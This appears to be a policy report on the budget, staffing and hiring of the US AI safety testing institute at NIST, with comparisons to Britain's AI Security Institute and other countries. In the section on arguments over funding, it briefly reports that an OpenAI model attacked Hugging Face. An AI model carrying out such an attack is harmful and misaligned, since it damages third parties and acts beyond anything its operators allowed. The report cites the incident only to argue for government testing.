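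Transformer spreads the loan over two years and adds $5 million to the $10 million appropriation, for a total of about $15 million in 2026. NIST's own figure of $11.0 million for the institute would bring the total to about $16 million. Payment in instalments would explain how a July 2024 award could still be supporting the institute two years later. The increase is temporary, and if 2026 was the second of the two years, the institute's funding fell back to roughly $10 million a year on 1 October, when it began FY2027 under a continuing resolution.

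GSA justified the award by noting that federal agencies had no standard process for evaluating AI systems before using them. It expected a central testing resource to save the government "billions of dollars", but published no calculation. The money was to pay for evaluation tools, tests of models and their safeguards, guidance and technical research. Temporary funding is better suited to building tools than to paying permanent staff, whose salaries continue after the last instalment. Stevens made a similar objection at the time, arguing that investment in AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations".

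### The arguments over more money

Obernolte mainly argues that the institute has too many duties for its budget. At a hearing in July 2026, he put its needs at "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. OpenAI had disclosed that week that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, and Obernolte said this showed how urgent the institute's work was. The attack shows why governments might want to test such systems, but a larger budget would not necessarily have prevented it, because the institute can test only what companies agree to show it.

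Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources", largely because it competes with private employers for experts. He did not endorse $100 million. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because it receives confidential findings that it can use to improve its products, and a favourable government test could reassure its customers.

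The argument from fiscal restraint is stronger within NIST's budget than in the federal budget as a whole. Kratsios told the July hearing that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). If Congress kept the House committee's total of $725.4 million for NIST's own research and raised the institute's funding from $15 million to $100 million, NIST would have to take $85 million, or about 12 percent of the total, from its other research. Congress could avoid this by enlarging the account. Lawmakers can find larger sums when they choose to, since the same House bill sets aside $274.6 million for research earmarks.

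There are also doubts about whether a federal office should test models at all. In January, Kratsios supported putting the institute into law but wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he considers NIST's strength. Obernolte had said at the same hearing that the institute's model evaluations are essential for building a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular sectors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays when AI companies are also building their own evaluation systems and hiring outside firms. Companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them, which is a reason to have a public tester. But the institute's agreements with companies are also voluntary, and more money would not change that. The institute has a clearer advantage in its access to classified knowledge of weapons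 and cyberattacks, which private evaluators may lack.

The case for delay rests on Obernolte's admission that nobody yet knows the right sum. He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. H.R. 9363 would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study the institute's funding needs, and the study could begin only after enactment. Congress does not need a final figure to approve a smaller increase, such as the one the administration has already requested.

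## Comparison with the UK institute and other countries

Advocates of a larger American institute often point to Britain, which set up its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the United States, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK institute tests many of the same models with a larger budget. Published estimates range from almost six times to eight times the US institute's budget, mainly because they use different totals for the American side.

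### The UK institute's money, staff and computing

In April 2023, the British government committed an initial £100 million to a taskforce on large AI models, which became the institute that November. The money evidently covered at least the financial years 2023/24 and 2024/25, because ministers promised at the institute's launch to continue the taskforce's 2024/25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the need remained. An even split between those two years would give £50 million a year.

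The later figures are annual and easier to compare. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), the UK institute's parent department, lists a budget of £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to 2029/30. Those four years add up to the £240 million that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported after the government set its multi-year budgets. That total has to be divided by four before it can be compared with the American $10 million.

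The plan does not provide for growth. DSIT describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations", and the drop from £66 million to £60 million is 9 percent before inflation. The department also warns that its final spending may not match these figures, because it intends to move money between years and programmes. The comparison is therefore between British plans and an American ceiling, and actual spending could differ from both.

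In October 2026 the British government added £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards, a 50% increase on the £240 million already planned, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by a trade association for technology companies, lists the £120 million but not the years it covers, so it cannot yet go into a yearly comparison. The ratios below leave it out and may therefore understate the gap.

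The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff by July, when DSIT (2026) published its annual report, not counting people who work on policy, operations and strategy. Transformer puts the institute's staff at more than three times the American total and its funding at almost six times, so on those figures it has up to twice as much money per employee. Its £66 million budget would come to £660,000 for each of 100 technical employees, far above government pay, so their salaries can account for only part of it. The rest presumably covers other staff, computing, contracts and grants.

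The UK institute can also use computers that it did not buy from its own budget. According to its website, the AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing through the AI Research Resource, a national pool, and a programme to build exascale machines, which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. The £1.5 billion is the value of public facilities that other researchers also use, so it is not an addition to the institute's £66 million. Priority access still saves the institute from building or renting machines of that size. The budget settlement that gave the institute its £240 million also funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, according to Civil Service World.

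### Why one estimate is six times and another eight

In July 2026 Transformer reported that the UK institute had almost six times the funding of its American counterpart. In November an Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the American allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget. The two estimates use different American totals, so they don't show that the gap widened over those four months. Transformer counted $15 million, including the loan, while the Associated Press counted only the $10 million that Congress provides.

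Both estimates imply nearly the same British budget, since almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million.

The official British figures fall in the same range. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the extra £120 million to $161 million, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound in October 2026. At that rate, £66 million is $88.4 million and £60 million is $80.4 million. The table divides each British budget by four versions of the American budget, two of which use NIST's figure of $11.0 million instead of Congress's $10 million.

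| UK budget | US $10 million (Congress's ceiling) | US $11.0 million (NIST's figure) | US $15 million (ceiling plus loan) | US $16 million (NIST's figure plus loan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million ($80.4 million) | 8.0 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| £66 million ($88.4 million) | 8.8 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Transformer's "almost six times" matches UK funding of £66 million against US funding of $15 million, and "one-eighth" matches £60 million against $10 million. Neither news outlet showed its calculation, so these pairings are a reconstruction, but they fit closely. They suggest that Transformer used a slightly old UK figure. By July 2026 the UK institute was in the 2026/27 financial year, for which £60 million was planned, although its website still listed £66 million per year. With the newer figure, Transformer's ratio would have been 5.4.

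Britain's budget year runs from April to March and America's from October to September, so half of the American FY2026 fell in the £66 million year and half in the £60 million year. The average is £63 million ($84.4 million), which is 8.4 times the American appropriation for FY2026 and 5.6 times the total with the loan. For FY2027, the ratio is about eight if the loan has run out and Congress leaves the appropriation at $10 million.

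Exchange rates affect the comparison less than the treatment of the loan does. If the pound rose or fell by ten cents, the ratio of £60 million to $10 million would change by 0.6. Market exchange rates also don't account for differences in pay. AI researchers generally earn more in the United States than in Britain, so $10 million probably pays for less work in Maryland than the equivalent sum would in London.

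Calculated the same way, the British budget would be 2.9 times the American one under the administration's request of $28.0 million for FY2027. Under the House committee's ceiling of $15 million, the ratio would be 5.4, or higher if the money for chip-security grants is excluded. If Congress appropriated the full $20 million that H.R. 9363 would authorize, the ratio would be 4.0. The $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act would put the American budget about a quarter above Britain's planned £60 million, though Britain's extra £120 million would narrow or reverse that lead.

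### The 2024 comparison with the EU, Canada and Singapore

In September 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, took up a point Representative Haley Stevens had made in committee, that the United States was spending too little on its institute given its importance in AI. The group's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), the best-known comparison with several countries, compared the American institute with those of the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore, and found that the United States had announced the least money.

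The group used a think tank, the International Center for Future Generations, as its source for each government's total announced funding, and converted the totals into dollars. It then divided them by the number of years they covered, which moved the United States from last place to "middling at best". It also compared the funding with private investment in AI, using Stanford University's AI Index, and argued that American spending on safety did not match American spending on development.

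The ranking by total funding is the weakest part of the comparison because governments announce money for periods of different lengths. The American figure of $10 million came from an annual appropriation, while Canada's 2024 budget, for instance, gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. Canada ranks well above the United States by total funding but below it by annual funding, so the United States' last place partly reflected its practice of funding agencies one year at a time.

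For its ranking by annual budget, the Center for AI Policy assumed that the EU's initial budget would last five years, because the EU had not said how long it would last. If the money was for three years, the EU's annual figure would be two-thirds higher, which could change its place among the small budgets. The Center also left out France and Japan, which had not yet announced budgets, and counted at most $10 million for the United States. Including the Technology Modernization Fund loan would have doubled the US total.

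Private investment is also a questionable basis for comparing the institutes' budgets. The cost of testing a model depends on the model and the risks being studied, not on how much investors have put into the company that built it. The American and British institutes test models from many of the same developers, so they face a similar amount of work, and their absolute budgets are a better guide to how much of it each can do. National investment is more relevant to how much testing each government should fund. Most of the leading developers are American, which is a reason to expect the US government to pay for at least as much testing as a foreign government does.

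Two years later, the American appropriation is still about $10 million. Britain's annual budget rose from about £50 million, if the first £100 million was split evenly, to £66 million, then fell to £60 million, with the additional £120 million still to come. The American institute has therefore fallen further behind Britain's since the comparison appeared, although the loan helped temporarily. Its position relative to the smaller institutes was never as bad as the headline suggested.

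### Whether the two institutes are comparable

The British and American institutes have different remits. The UK institute studies how AI could influence people's views, how society could become more resilient as AI spreads, and how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, listed fraud and child sexual abuse among the UK institute's concerns, alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Lutnick's mission statement for the American institute does not mention fraud, child sexual abuse or the influence of AI on opinion.

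Part of the British budget therefore pays for work that the American institute was never asked to do. But such work would explain the whole gap only if the UK institute spent about seven-eighths of its £60 million on it, or about four-fifths if the American total includes the loan. That is implausible, because testing the most advanced models for cyber misuse and weak safeguards is central to both institutes. The American institute also has duties with no obvious British equivalent, such as checking Chinese models for propaganda and opposing foreign rules on AI.

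Another difference is that the UK institute gives money to outside researchers. It advertises more than £15 million in grants, mostly through the Alignment Project, which funds research into keeping advanced AI systems under control. The institute's own contribution to the project is smaller than the advertised total. According to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*, the other funders include Canada's institute, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies.

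Even after a generous allowance for grants, the UK institute has much more money than its American counterpart. If it had paid the entire £15 million itself, in a single year, from its lower budget of £60 million, it would have had £45 million ($60.3 million) left for its own work. That is six times the American appropriation and four times the American total with the loan. All of these assumptions favour the United States, so four times is close to a minimum for 2026.

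Testing by other agencies is harder to adjust for. The American institute draws on the other agencies in its TRAINS task force, and the $10 million does not include what those agencies spend. The Energy Department alone has national-security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Total American spending on AI testing must be higher than the institute's budget and could be higher than Britain's.

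Britain also divides the work among several bodies. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* lists the Home Office, the defence ministry's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research as partners of the UK institute. The October 2026 package included at least £415 million for AI security, by techUK's count. Less than a third of that, £120 million, was for the institute, and most of the rest was for biosecurity and cyber defence. Neither government publishes a total for model testing across all its agencies, so the ratio of six or eight to one applies only to the two institutes.

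The US institute also benefits somewhat from British spending. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding to share research and model testing, and the UK institute publishes Inspect, its evaluation software, for anyone to use. This saves the US institute some duplicated work. However, it cannot choose which models the UK institute tests or which risks it prioritizes, and it cannot easily rely on an ally for tests that depend on American secrets.

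The UK institute's influence comes from more than its budget. Like its American counterpart, it has no regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director was previously the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer reports that it has more influence across government than the US institute and that more of its findings appear in companies' model reports, and doubts that matching its budget alone would give the US institute the same authority.

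The difference in how far ahead each institute can plan may matter more for day-to-day management. Since 2025, the UK institute has had a budget figure for each year through March 2030, so it can hire for or commission work that takes several years. In late November 2026, the American institute had a stopgap budget that ran to 11 December.

The British plan is not secure, though. In 2026 a new government under Andy Burnham decided to disband DSIT and move its work into a larger department for business, science and trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, which he equated to three generations of the most advanced models. He asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum. The government will also review departmental budgets in 2027, and techUK's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) noted that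 the chancellor had hinted at cuts.

Britain found the money more easily partly because its institute belongs to a department with a much larger research budget than NIST's. DSIT planned to spend £58.5 billion on research and development over the four years from 2026/27, and the institute's £240 million is 0.4 percent of that. NIST has $843.9 million for its own research in FY2026. To match the British institute's £60 million a year, it would have to give the American institute 9.5 percent of that budget, about eight times the present share, and take the difference from its other laboratories. Britain's nearest equivalent to NIST's traditional work is the National Measurement System, which has a planned budget of £131 million for 2026/27. If the British government had put its AI institute there without increasing that budget, the institute's £60 million would have taken almost half of it.

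## Employees: numbers, hiring and pay

The institute spends most of its money on people, but no official count of its employees appears to be public. NIST's budget submission groups the institute's positions with the agency's other AI positions. Outside descriptions rarely distinguish employees from people lent or paid by other organisations.

### What is known about the headcount

NIST had roughly 3,400 employees in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and the institute employed a tiny fraction of them. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, an advertisement for a research scientist, called the hiring team a "small, high-powered group". NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams and describes them as small. Neither gives a headcount. By November 2026 the institute had lost some staff, and ABC News called it "tiny".

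The only numerical evidence of the American institute's technical headcount is a July 2026 comparison in Transformer, which gave the UK institute more than three times as many staff. If that ratio also applies to technical staff, of whom the UK institute had more than 100, the American institute had about 30. Both figures are minimums and Transformer was probably counting all staff, so the evidence supports no estimate more precise than "a few dozen". There is no comparable evidence for 2024 or 2025.

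More people work with the institute than it employs. Detailees remain employees of their home agencies, and contractors work for outside firms. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also offers guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profit groups. The institute's Applied Systems team, which studies how AI performs in real workplaces, also takes part in a National Academies research associateship programme. These people do not necessarily draw salaries from the $10 million.

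In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the institute. They would be about a tenth of its roughly 30 staff.

### The 2024 hiring freeze

NIST froze hiring in the year the institute was supposed to build its first team. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, told the House Science Committee on 22 May 2024 that the agency had done so because Congress had cut its FY2024 budget. NIST had also reduced its number of students and postdocs and cut back some programmes, according to *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (Taylor, 2024), written for the American Institute of Physics.

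Locascio said NIST had to "stop hiring and filling gaps", according to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*. House Republicans were proposing a further 6 percent cut for FY2025, and she said NIST would have to consider reducing its workforce if the cut passed. At the time, the agency was asking for $47.5 million more for AI research, according to Axios (2024).

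The hearing took place two months after Congress approved the institute's first $10 million and three months before OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements. It is unclear whether the freeze covered the institute. The institute had its own money, so it may have been able to recruit while the laboratories could not, but it would still have had trouble borrowing staff from laboratories that were leaving vacancies unfilled. Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, praised NIST's AI work but said the agency's resources were "spread exceptionally thin" and worried that its new responsibilities might take attention away from its core programmes.

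### How NIST hires a tester

For many federal jobs, officials rate and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. NIST can skip these steps for the institute's technical jobs because it has direct-hire authority, which agencies use for occupations with too few candidates. A vacancy on USAJOBS, the federal government's recruitment site, cites a "severe shortage of candidates". The job is on the Frontier Assessment team, which compares the capabilities of American and foreign models and works with developers to test models before deployment.

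An applicant submits a résumé of no more than two pages and answers questions about technical experience. Four essay questions are optional, and applicants must certify that they did not use AI to answer them. Human resources staff then check who is eligible and refer every qualified applicant to the hiring official. The same vacancy announcement can fill more than one job.

The institute hires at two levels of NIST's pay system, ZP-IV and ZP-V. The lower level requires a year of specialised experience equivalent to GS-12 on the 15-grade General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. The higher level requires a year equivalent to GS-14 and experience of leading technical work. A degree cannot substitute for this experience. In its USAJOBS notice, the Applied Systems team also asks for a record of peer-reviewed publications, which favours academics over engineers whose best work is proprietary.

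Direct hiring removes some steps, but the total hiring time is uncertain. NIST accepted applications for the research scientist job from 4 to 29 December 2025, and for an Agent Security job from 3 to 23 February 2026. Neither notice set a deadline for choosing a candidate or for the new employee to start. If NIST opens a vacancy when a developer offers a model for testing, the new tester is therefore unlikely to start before the model's release.

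Several conditions narrow the field of candidates:

- Employees must be US citizens, which excludes the many foreign nationals who work in American AI research.
- They must work in person in Washington or San Francisco.
- They must pass a drug test and be "suitable for Federal employment".
- They must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards.

The disclosure matters particularly for recruits from AI companies. Someone who still owns shares in a developer has a financial interest in the results of tests on its models, and may have to sell the shares or stay out of those tests.

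Neither USAJOBS notice lists a security clearance as a condition. This makes hiring easier, but a new employee without a clearance would have to obtain one before joining the classified testing that the institute's newer agreements allow. Until then, the institute would need cleared people from elsewhere to do that testing.

The jobs are also less secure than federal jobs once were. NIST can extend the appointments for up to four years without a new competition, and may require a one-year trial period. At the end of the trial, the employee loses the job unless NIST certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Good performance does not guarantee certification, because the factors also include the agency's needs and the efficiency of the federal service.

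By 30 September 2026, none of the institute's six teams was hiring. NIST's careers page gives no reason. Stopping recruitment then would have been sensible, because a stopgap budget started the next day and the loan may have been at an end, but the teams may have stopped earlier.

### Pay and its legal limit

The research scientist job advertised in December 2025 paid between $120,579 and $195,200 a year. Two months later, FreshGovJobs' *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026), a repost of a federal vacancy, listed $121,785 to $197,200, about 1 percent higher.

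The top of the December range is the 2025 Washington-area salary for the highest step of GS-15, the top grade of the General Schedule, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. NIST's separate pay system gives managers more freedom to reward performance, but pay for the advertised jobs is capped at the same amount.

IFP names two ways NIST can pay more: special authorities for senior scientific and technical positions, and the "excepted service", which covers federal jobs outside the normal competitive hiring rules. It recommends them for senior researchers and team leaders, because it thinks the institute will have to pay these staff more than the GS-15 limit to compete with industry. H.R. 9363 would cap the number of technical experts hired under special rules at 15, though 15 people would be a large share of the technical staff in an office of a few dozen.

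Officials in both Trump administrations have described private pay as a serious obstacle to hiring. Lynne Parker, who worked on AI policy in the first administration, warned that much higher wages lure experts to private laboratories (Frazier, 2025, *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*). Kratsios, the current science adviser, made the same point at the July 2026 House hearing. Neither gave a figure for the pay gap, and comparing salaries alone would understate it, because AI companies often give employees shares and the government cannot.

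The institute also competes for staff with other federal agencies. The Biden administration had hired 250 AI practitioners across the government by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 AI and technology experts in the year to September 2025, according to Frazier. The institute could offer these candidates unusual work, including access to unreleased models, but could not pay them much more than other agencies could.

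### How many testers $10 million can pay for

IFP's estimates put the cost of each employee at about $350,000, based on a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST. At that rate, the institute's whole $10 million would pay for 28 or 29 employees.

The institute also needs computing and outside expertise. IFP adds 10 percent to employee costs for other overheads, then sets contracts and grants at 10 percent of that total and computing at 8 percent. It expects one support employee, such as a manager or an operations specialist, for every six to ten technical employees.

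The table applies these assumptions to three budgets: the $10 million Congress usually provides, the roughly $15 million available in 2026 with the loan, and the $28.0 million the administration requested for FY2027. Amounts are rounded and in millions of dollars.

| | $10 million | $15 million | $28 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and grants | 0.85 | 1.27 | 2.37 |
| Computing | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.90 |
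| Other overheads | 0.77 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| Left for employees | 7.70 | 11.56 | 21.57 |
| Employees at $350,000 each | 22 | 33 | about 62 |
| Of these, technical staff | 19 to 20 | 28 to 30 | 53 to 56 |

On these assumptions, the institute's regular appropriation pays for about 20 technical employees. Some of them write guidance or manage agreements with companies, so fewer would be available to test models.

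The result depends heavily on salaries. IFP uses the same high salary for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrative staff and understates that of senior researchers. If every employee earned the lowest salary advertised in December 2025, the calculation would give about 35 employees instead of 22, but it would be hard to recruit experienced engineers at that salary. The computing assumption has less effect. Doubling it to 16 percent would mean one or two fewer employees.

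NIST's own plans suggest IFP's estimate is realistic. In its FY2027 request, the agency asks for roughly $470,000 per new AI position, which would also have to cover computing and contracts. At that rate, $10 million would support about 21 people.

The $15 million column also fits the rough estimate of 30 technical employees in July 2026. If the institute used the loan to pay people, returning to $10 million would leave 11 of 33 employees without funding. NIST has not published how it divided the money, and a fund meant for modernising technology may have paid mostly for software, computing and contracts. In that case, the institute would lose fewer people but have less to spend on those things.

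### A strong team with many subjects to cover

The institute is small, but Transformer reported that many people consider its staff some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its best-known recruit is Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led work at OpenAI on alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

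This is reasonable evidence that the institute can attract able people, but weaker evidence about how good its work is, because reputation partly reflects where people worked before. The 40 evaluations could range from a quick run of existing questions to weeks of attacks on a new model, and the total does not show how many were of each type.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the American one, according to Transformer. But the UK institute has more than three times the staff, so it should find more vulnerabilities even if its people are no better. Some of the American institute's confidential findings may also never appear in a public report.

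The range of subjects the staff must cover is a greater difficulty than the quality of the staff. The institute has six teams, which cover agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, frontier assessment, and partnerships. Splitting 22 employees evenly would give each team three or four people, with no one set aside for management. A specialist in protein design cannot easily replace a specialist in software vulnerabilities, so one resignation could remove most of the institute's knowledge of a subject.

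Releases by different companies can also overlap. If two of the five developers with testing agreements submitted models in the same fortnight, a four-person cyber team could assign two people to each model or test one after the other. Splitting the team would make both tests shallower, while testing the models in turn might mean that one was released before the institute had tested it.

Automation is of limited help because people still have to interpret the results. IFP notes that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. They also have to try different supporting software around the model, since a poor setup can hide its abilities.

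Building tests takes more work than running them. IFP estimates that, to do all its tasks properly, the institute would need $24.6 million a year to develop evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the state of AI. At $350,000 per person, $24.6 million would pay for about 70 people, more than three times the whole staff that $10 million supports. IFP argues that much of the development work comes early, because a finished set of tests can last for years without major updates. A small team could therefore become more productive over time. But an old test distinguishes less between models as they get better at the task, and IFP considers detecting backdoors an unsolved research problem.

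IFP estimates that a minimal version of the institute would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The minimal version would run the core tests for weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda and backdoors, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. IFP advocates a larger institute, so its estimate is not neutral, but it consulted evaluation organisations and published its calculations, and its minimal figure is close to the $28.0 million the administration requested.

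### Kratsios's proposal for tours of duty

At the July hearing, Kratsios proposed recruiting talented people for "tours of duty", in which they would temporarily leave private jobs to test models for the government. He acknowledged that this "does require resources", according to FedScoop, but did not specify the tours' length or budget.

Short tours of duty could help with hiring in some respects. An engineer might accept lower pay for two years but not for a whole career, and someone who had just left an AI developer would know how the newest models work. The existing appointments, which NIST can extend for up to four years, already resemble such tours, so the institute could start without a new law if it had the money.

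With 22 employees on two-year tours, the institute would have to recruit 11 replacements a year, or almost one a month. Four-year tours would reduce that to five or six. Each replacement would need time to learn the institute's tests and, for classified work, to obtain a clearance. The one-year trial period would take up half of a two-year tour. In September 2026 the institute was not recruiting for any team, so it could not have run such a rotation.

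Paying 20 technical employees an extra $100,000 a year each would cost $2 million, a fifth of the current appropriation, before any increase in benefits. IFP suggests that private money could help through the EPIC Act, a bill to create a non-profit NIST Foundation that could fund fellowships. But if AI developers contributed, they would be helping to pay the people who test their models.

Tours of duty would also bring in people who had recently worked for a developer and might soon return to one. During a tour they could see competitors' unreleased models and confidential test results. The institute would need rules on which companies' models each recruit may test and what they may do after they leave. On a team of three or four, excluding one person from a test would remove at least a quarter of its staff.

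## Detailees, consortium members and company help

The institute relies partly on outside people and organisations. Other agencies and universities lend it staff, security agencies contribute experts, consortium members advise on testing methods, and AI developers supply the models it tests. NIST has not published the value of this help or the number of hours involved, and most of it is not included in the institute's budget of about $10 million a year. The table shows who pays for each kind of help and how it can end.

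| Source of help | Who pays | What the institute gets | Who directs the work | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailee from a federal agency | The home agency, sometimes with repayment by the institute | An extra employee for a limited time | The institute | The term runs out or the home agency recalls the person |
| Person lent by a university or non-profit group | The lender and the institute, in agreed shares | An extra employee for a limited time | The institute | The term runs out or either side ends it early |
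| Agency in the TRAINS task force | The agency | Weapons and cyber experts, equipment | The institute as chair, though each agency controls its own staff | The agency gives its experts other work |
| Consortium member | The member | Advice, data and tools | NIST, through task groups | The member leaves or NIST halts the work |
| Developer with a testing agreement | The developer supplies the model and the institute pays its own testers | Access to models before and after release | The institute | The developer stops supplying models |

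### Lent staff

There seems to be no public count of the institute's detailees. The institute had slightly over 20 staff in late 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the government could bring in AI experts during a crisis. Even three or four detailees would make a difference in an office of that size.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, non-profit organisations and state and local governments lend staff to a federal agency and share the cost. If a university paid half of the institute's top advertised salary of $195,200, the institute would save almost $98,000 a year. An assignment lasts up to two years and can be extended to four, but either side can end it early.

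The act excludes for-profit companies, so an AI developer cannot use it to lend an engineer to the institute. This avoids a conflict of interest but shuts out many of the people who know the newest models best. The institute could instead appoint someone from a company as a temporary expert or consultant. People on those appointments may not do work that regular employees already do, which limits their use at the institute because its regular employees test models. Another hiring authority, Schedule A, allows a wider range of work but does not provide for sharing the cost. The Institute for Law & AI found that even these faster routes routinely take three to six months.

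Several of the institute's first leaders came from universities or from elsewhere in the government. Rob Reich became a senior adviser while on public service leave from Stanford University, according to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024). Adam Russell of the University of Southern California became chief vision officer, and the U.S. Department of Commerce still described him as the director of an AI division at the university. Mara Campbell, the acting chief operating officer, came from another Commerce bureau, where she managed internal operations for 300 staff. Mark Latonero, the head of international engagement, came from the White House science office. It is unclear how the universities and the institute divided the cost of employing Reich and Russell, or whether Russell was formally on loan. Reich had a university post to return to, so at least part of the institute's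 leadership was temporary from its first months.

When a detailee's home organization recalls them, the institute loses their knowledge of its tests as well as their labour. A replacement for classified work may need a security clearance, which typically takes several months at the secret level and can take more than a year at the highest levels. A developer is unlikely to delay a release that long.

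The agencies that might lend staff are short of AI experts too. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, but some later resigned or accepted the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer. People interviewed for the Institute for Law & AI's study also described a shortage of staff who can manage projects combining AI with cybersecurity, and a steady loss of those who understand both AI and biology. The AI Safety Institute needs people with the same skills for its own tests, so it is asking other agencies for the staff they are least able to lend.

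The institute can also lose staff to other offices. Under the October 2026 plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, the officials would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to a Reuters summary of The Information's reporting. It is unclear whether they would return or whether the institute would keep paying them.

### Experts from other agencies

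The institute launched its TRAINS task force in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories among the first participants, along with the Defense Department's central AI office and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. By May 2026 the task force had participants from more than ten agencies. Each member agreed to lend expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, and to work with the others on new tests, risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. This work covers subjects including nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, none of which has its own team at the institute.

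These agencies mainly supply classified knowledge and people cleared to use it. For example, much of the information needed to tell whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear device, or only sounds plausible, is classified. An expert at a national laboratory could write the test questions, judge the answers, and tell the institute's staff in general terms whether the model had given real help. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the company agreements announced in May 2026 allow for this by letting evaluators from across the government take part through the task force.

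The institute chairs the task force but does not control its members' budgets or staff. NIST says the institute's mission includes developing and conducting evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that mission, and he cannot order other departments to supply people. If a cyberattack and a model release came in the same week, the NSA could reasonably keep its experts working on the cyberattack.

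The national laboratories may be the most dependable source of help. One person interviewed for the Institute for Law & AI's study said they were less understaffed than elsewhere, and thought they had more AI expertise than people generally realise. The institute would struggle to test for nuclear risks without them. By 2025, the laboratories also had access to some of OpenAI's models through a separate partnership with the company, which gave them a way to study advanced models without the institute.

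### The consortium's terms

The consortium is far larger than the task force. NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). It launched the consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, and membership later passed 280. Members include state and local governments, non-profit groups and companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

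The standard contract for consortium members is a cooperative research and development agreement, which covers joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation. By law, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not money, so members pay their own staff. Members can contribute money as well as staff and equipment. NIST makes separate agreements with organisations that cannot legally sign the standard contract.

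When the consortium launched, members also paid a $1,000 annual fee, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. If all 280 paid it, NIST would collect $280,000 a year, less than the $350,000 that IFP estimates the institute needs for one employee. It is unclear whether the fee still applies.

The in-kind contributions could be worth much more. In its founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST asked for expertise in 17 fields, including red-teaming, psychometrics and economic analysis. It also expected models, data or products, infrastructure for joint projects, and space for visiting researchers and conferences. Applicants had to describe what they would bring, but NIST selected from complete applications in the order they arrived. That was a poor way to find the best testers, though a reasonable one for assembling a broad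 group of advisers.

### What the consortium produced

The consortium's first groups covered red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarks for AI-generated content. An early plan also included a group on society and technology. Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research organisation Data & Society, attended the planning workshop in November 2023 and asked that every group address civil-society concerns such as discrimination. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) reports that NIST did not adopt her suggestion and turned the society group into the one on safety and security.

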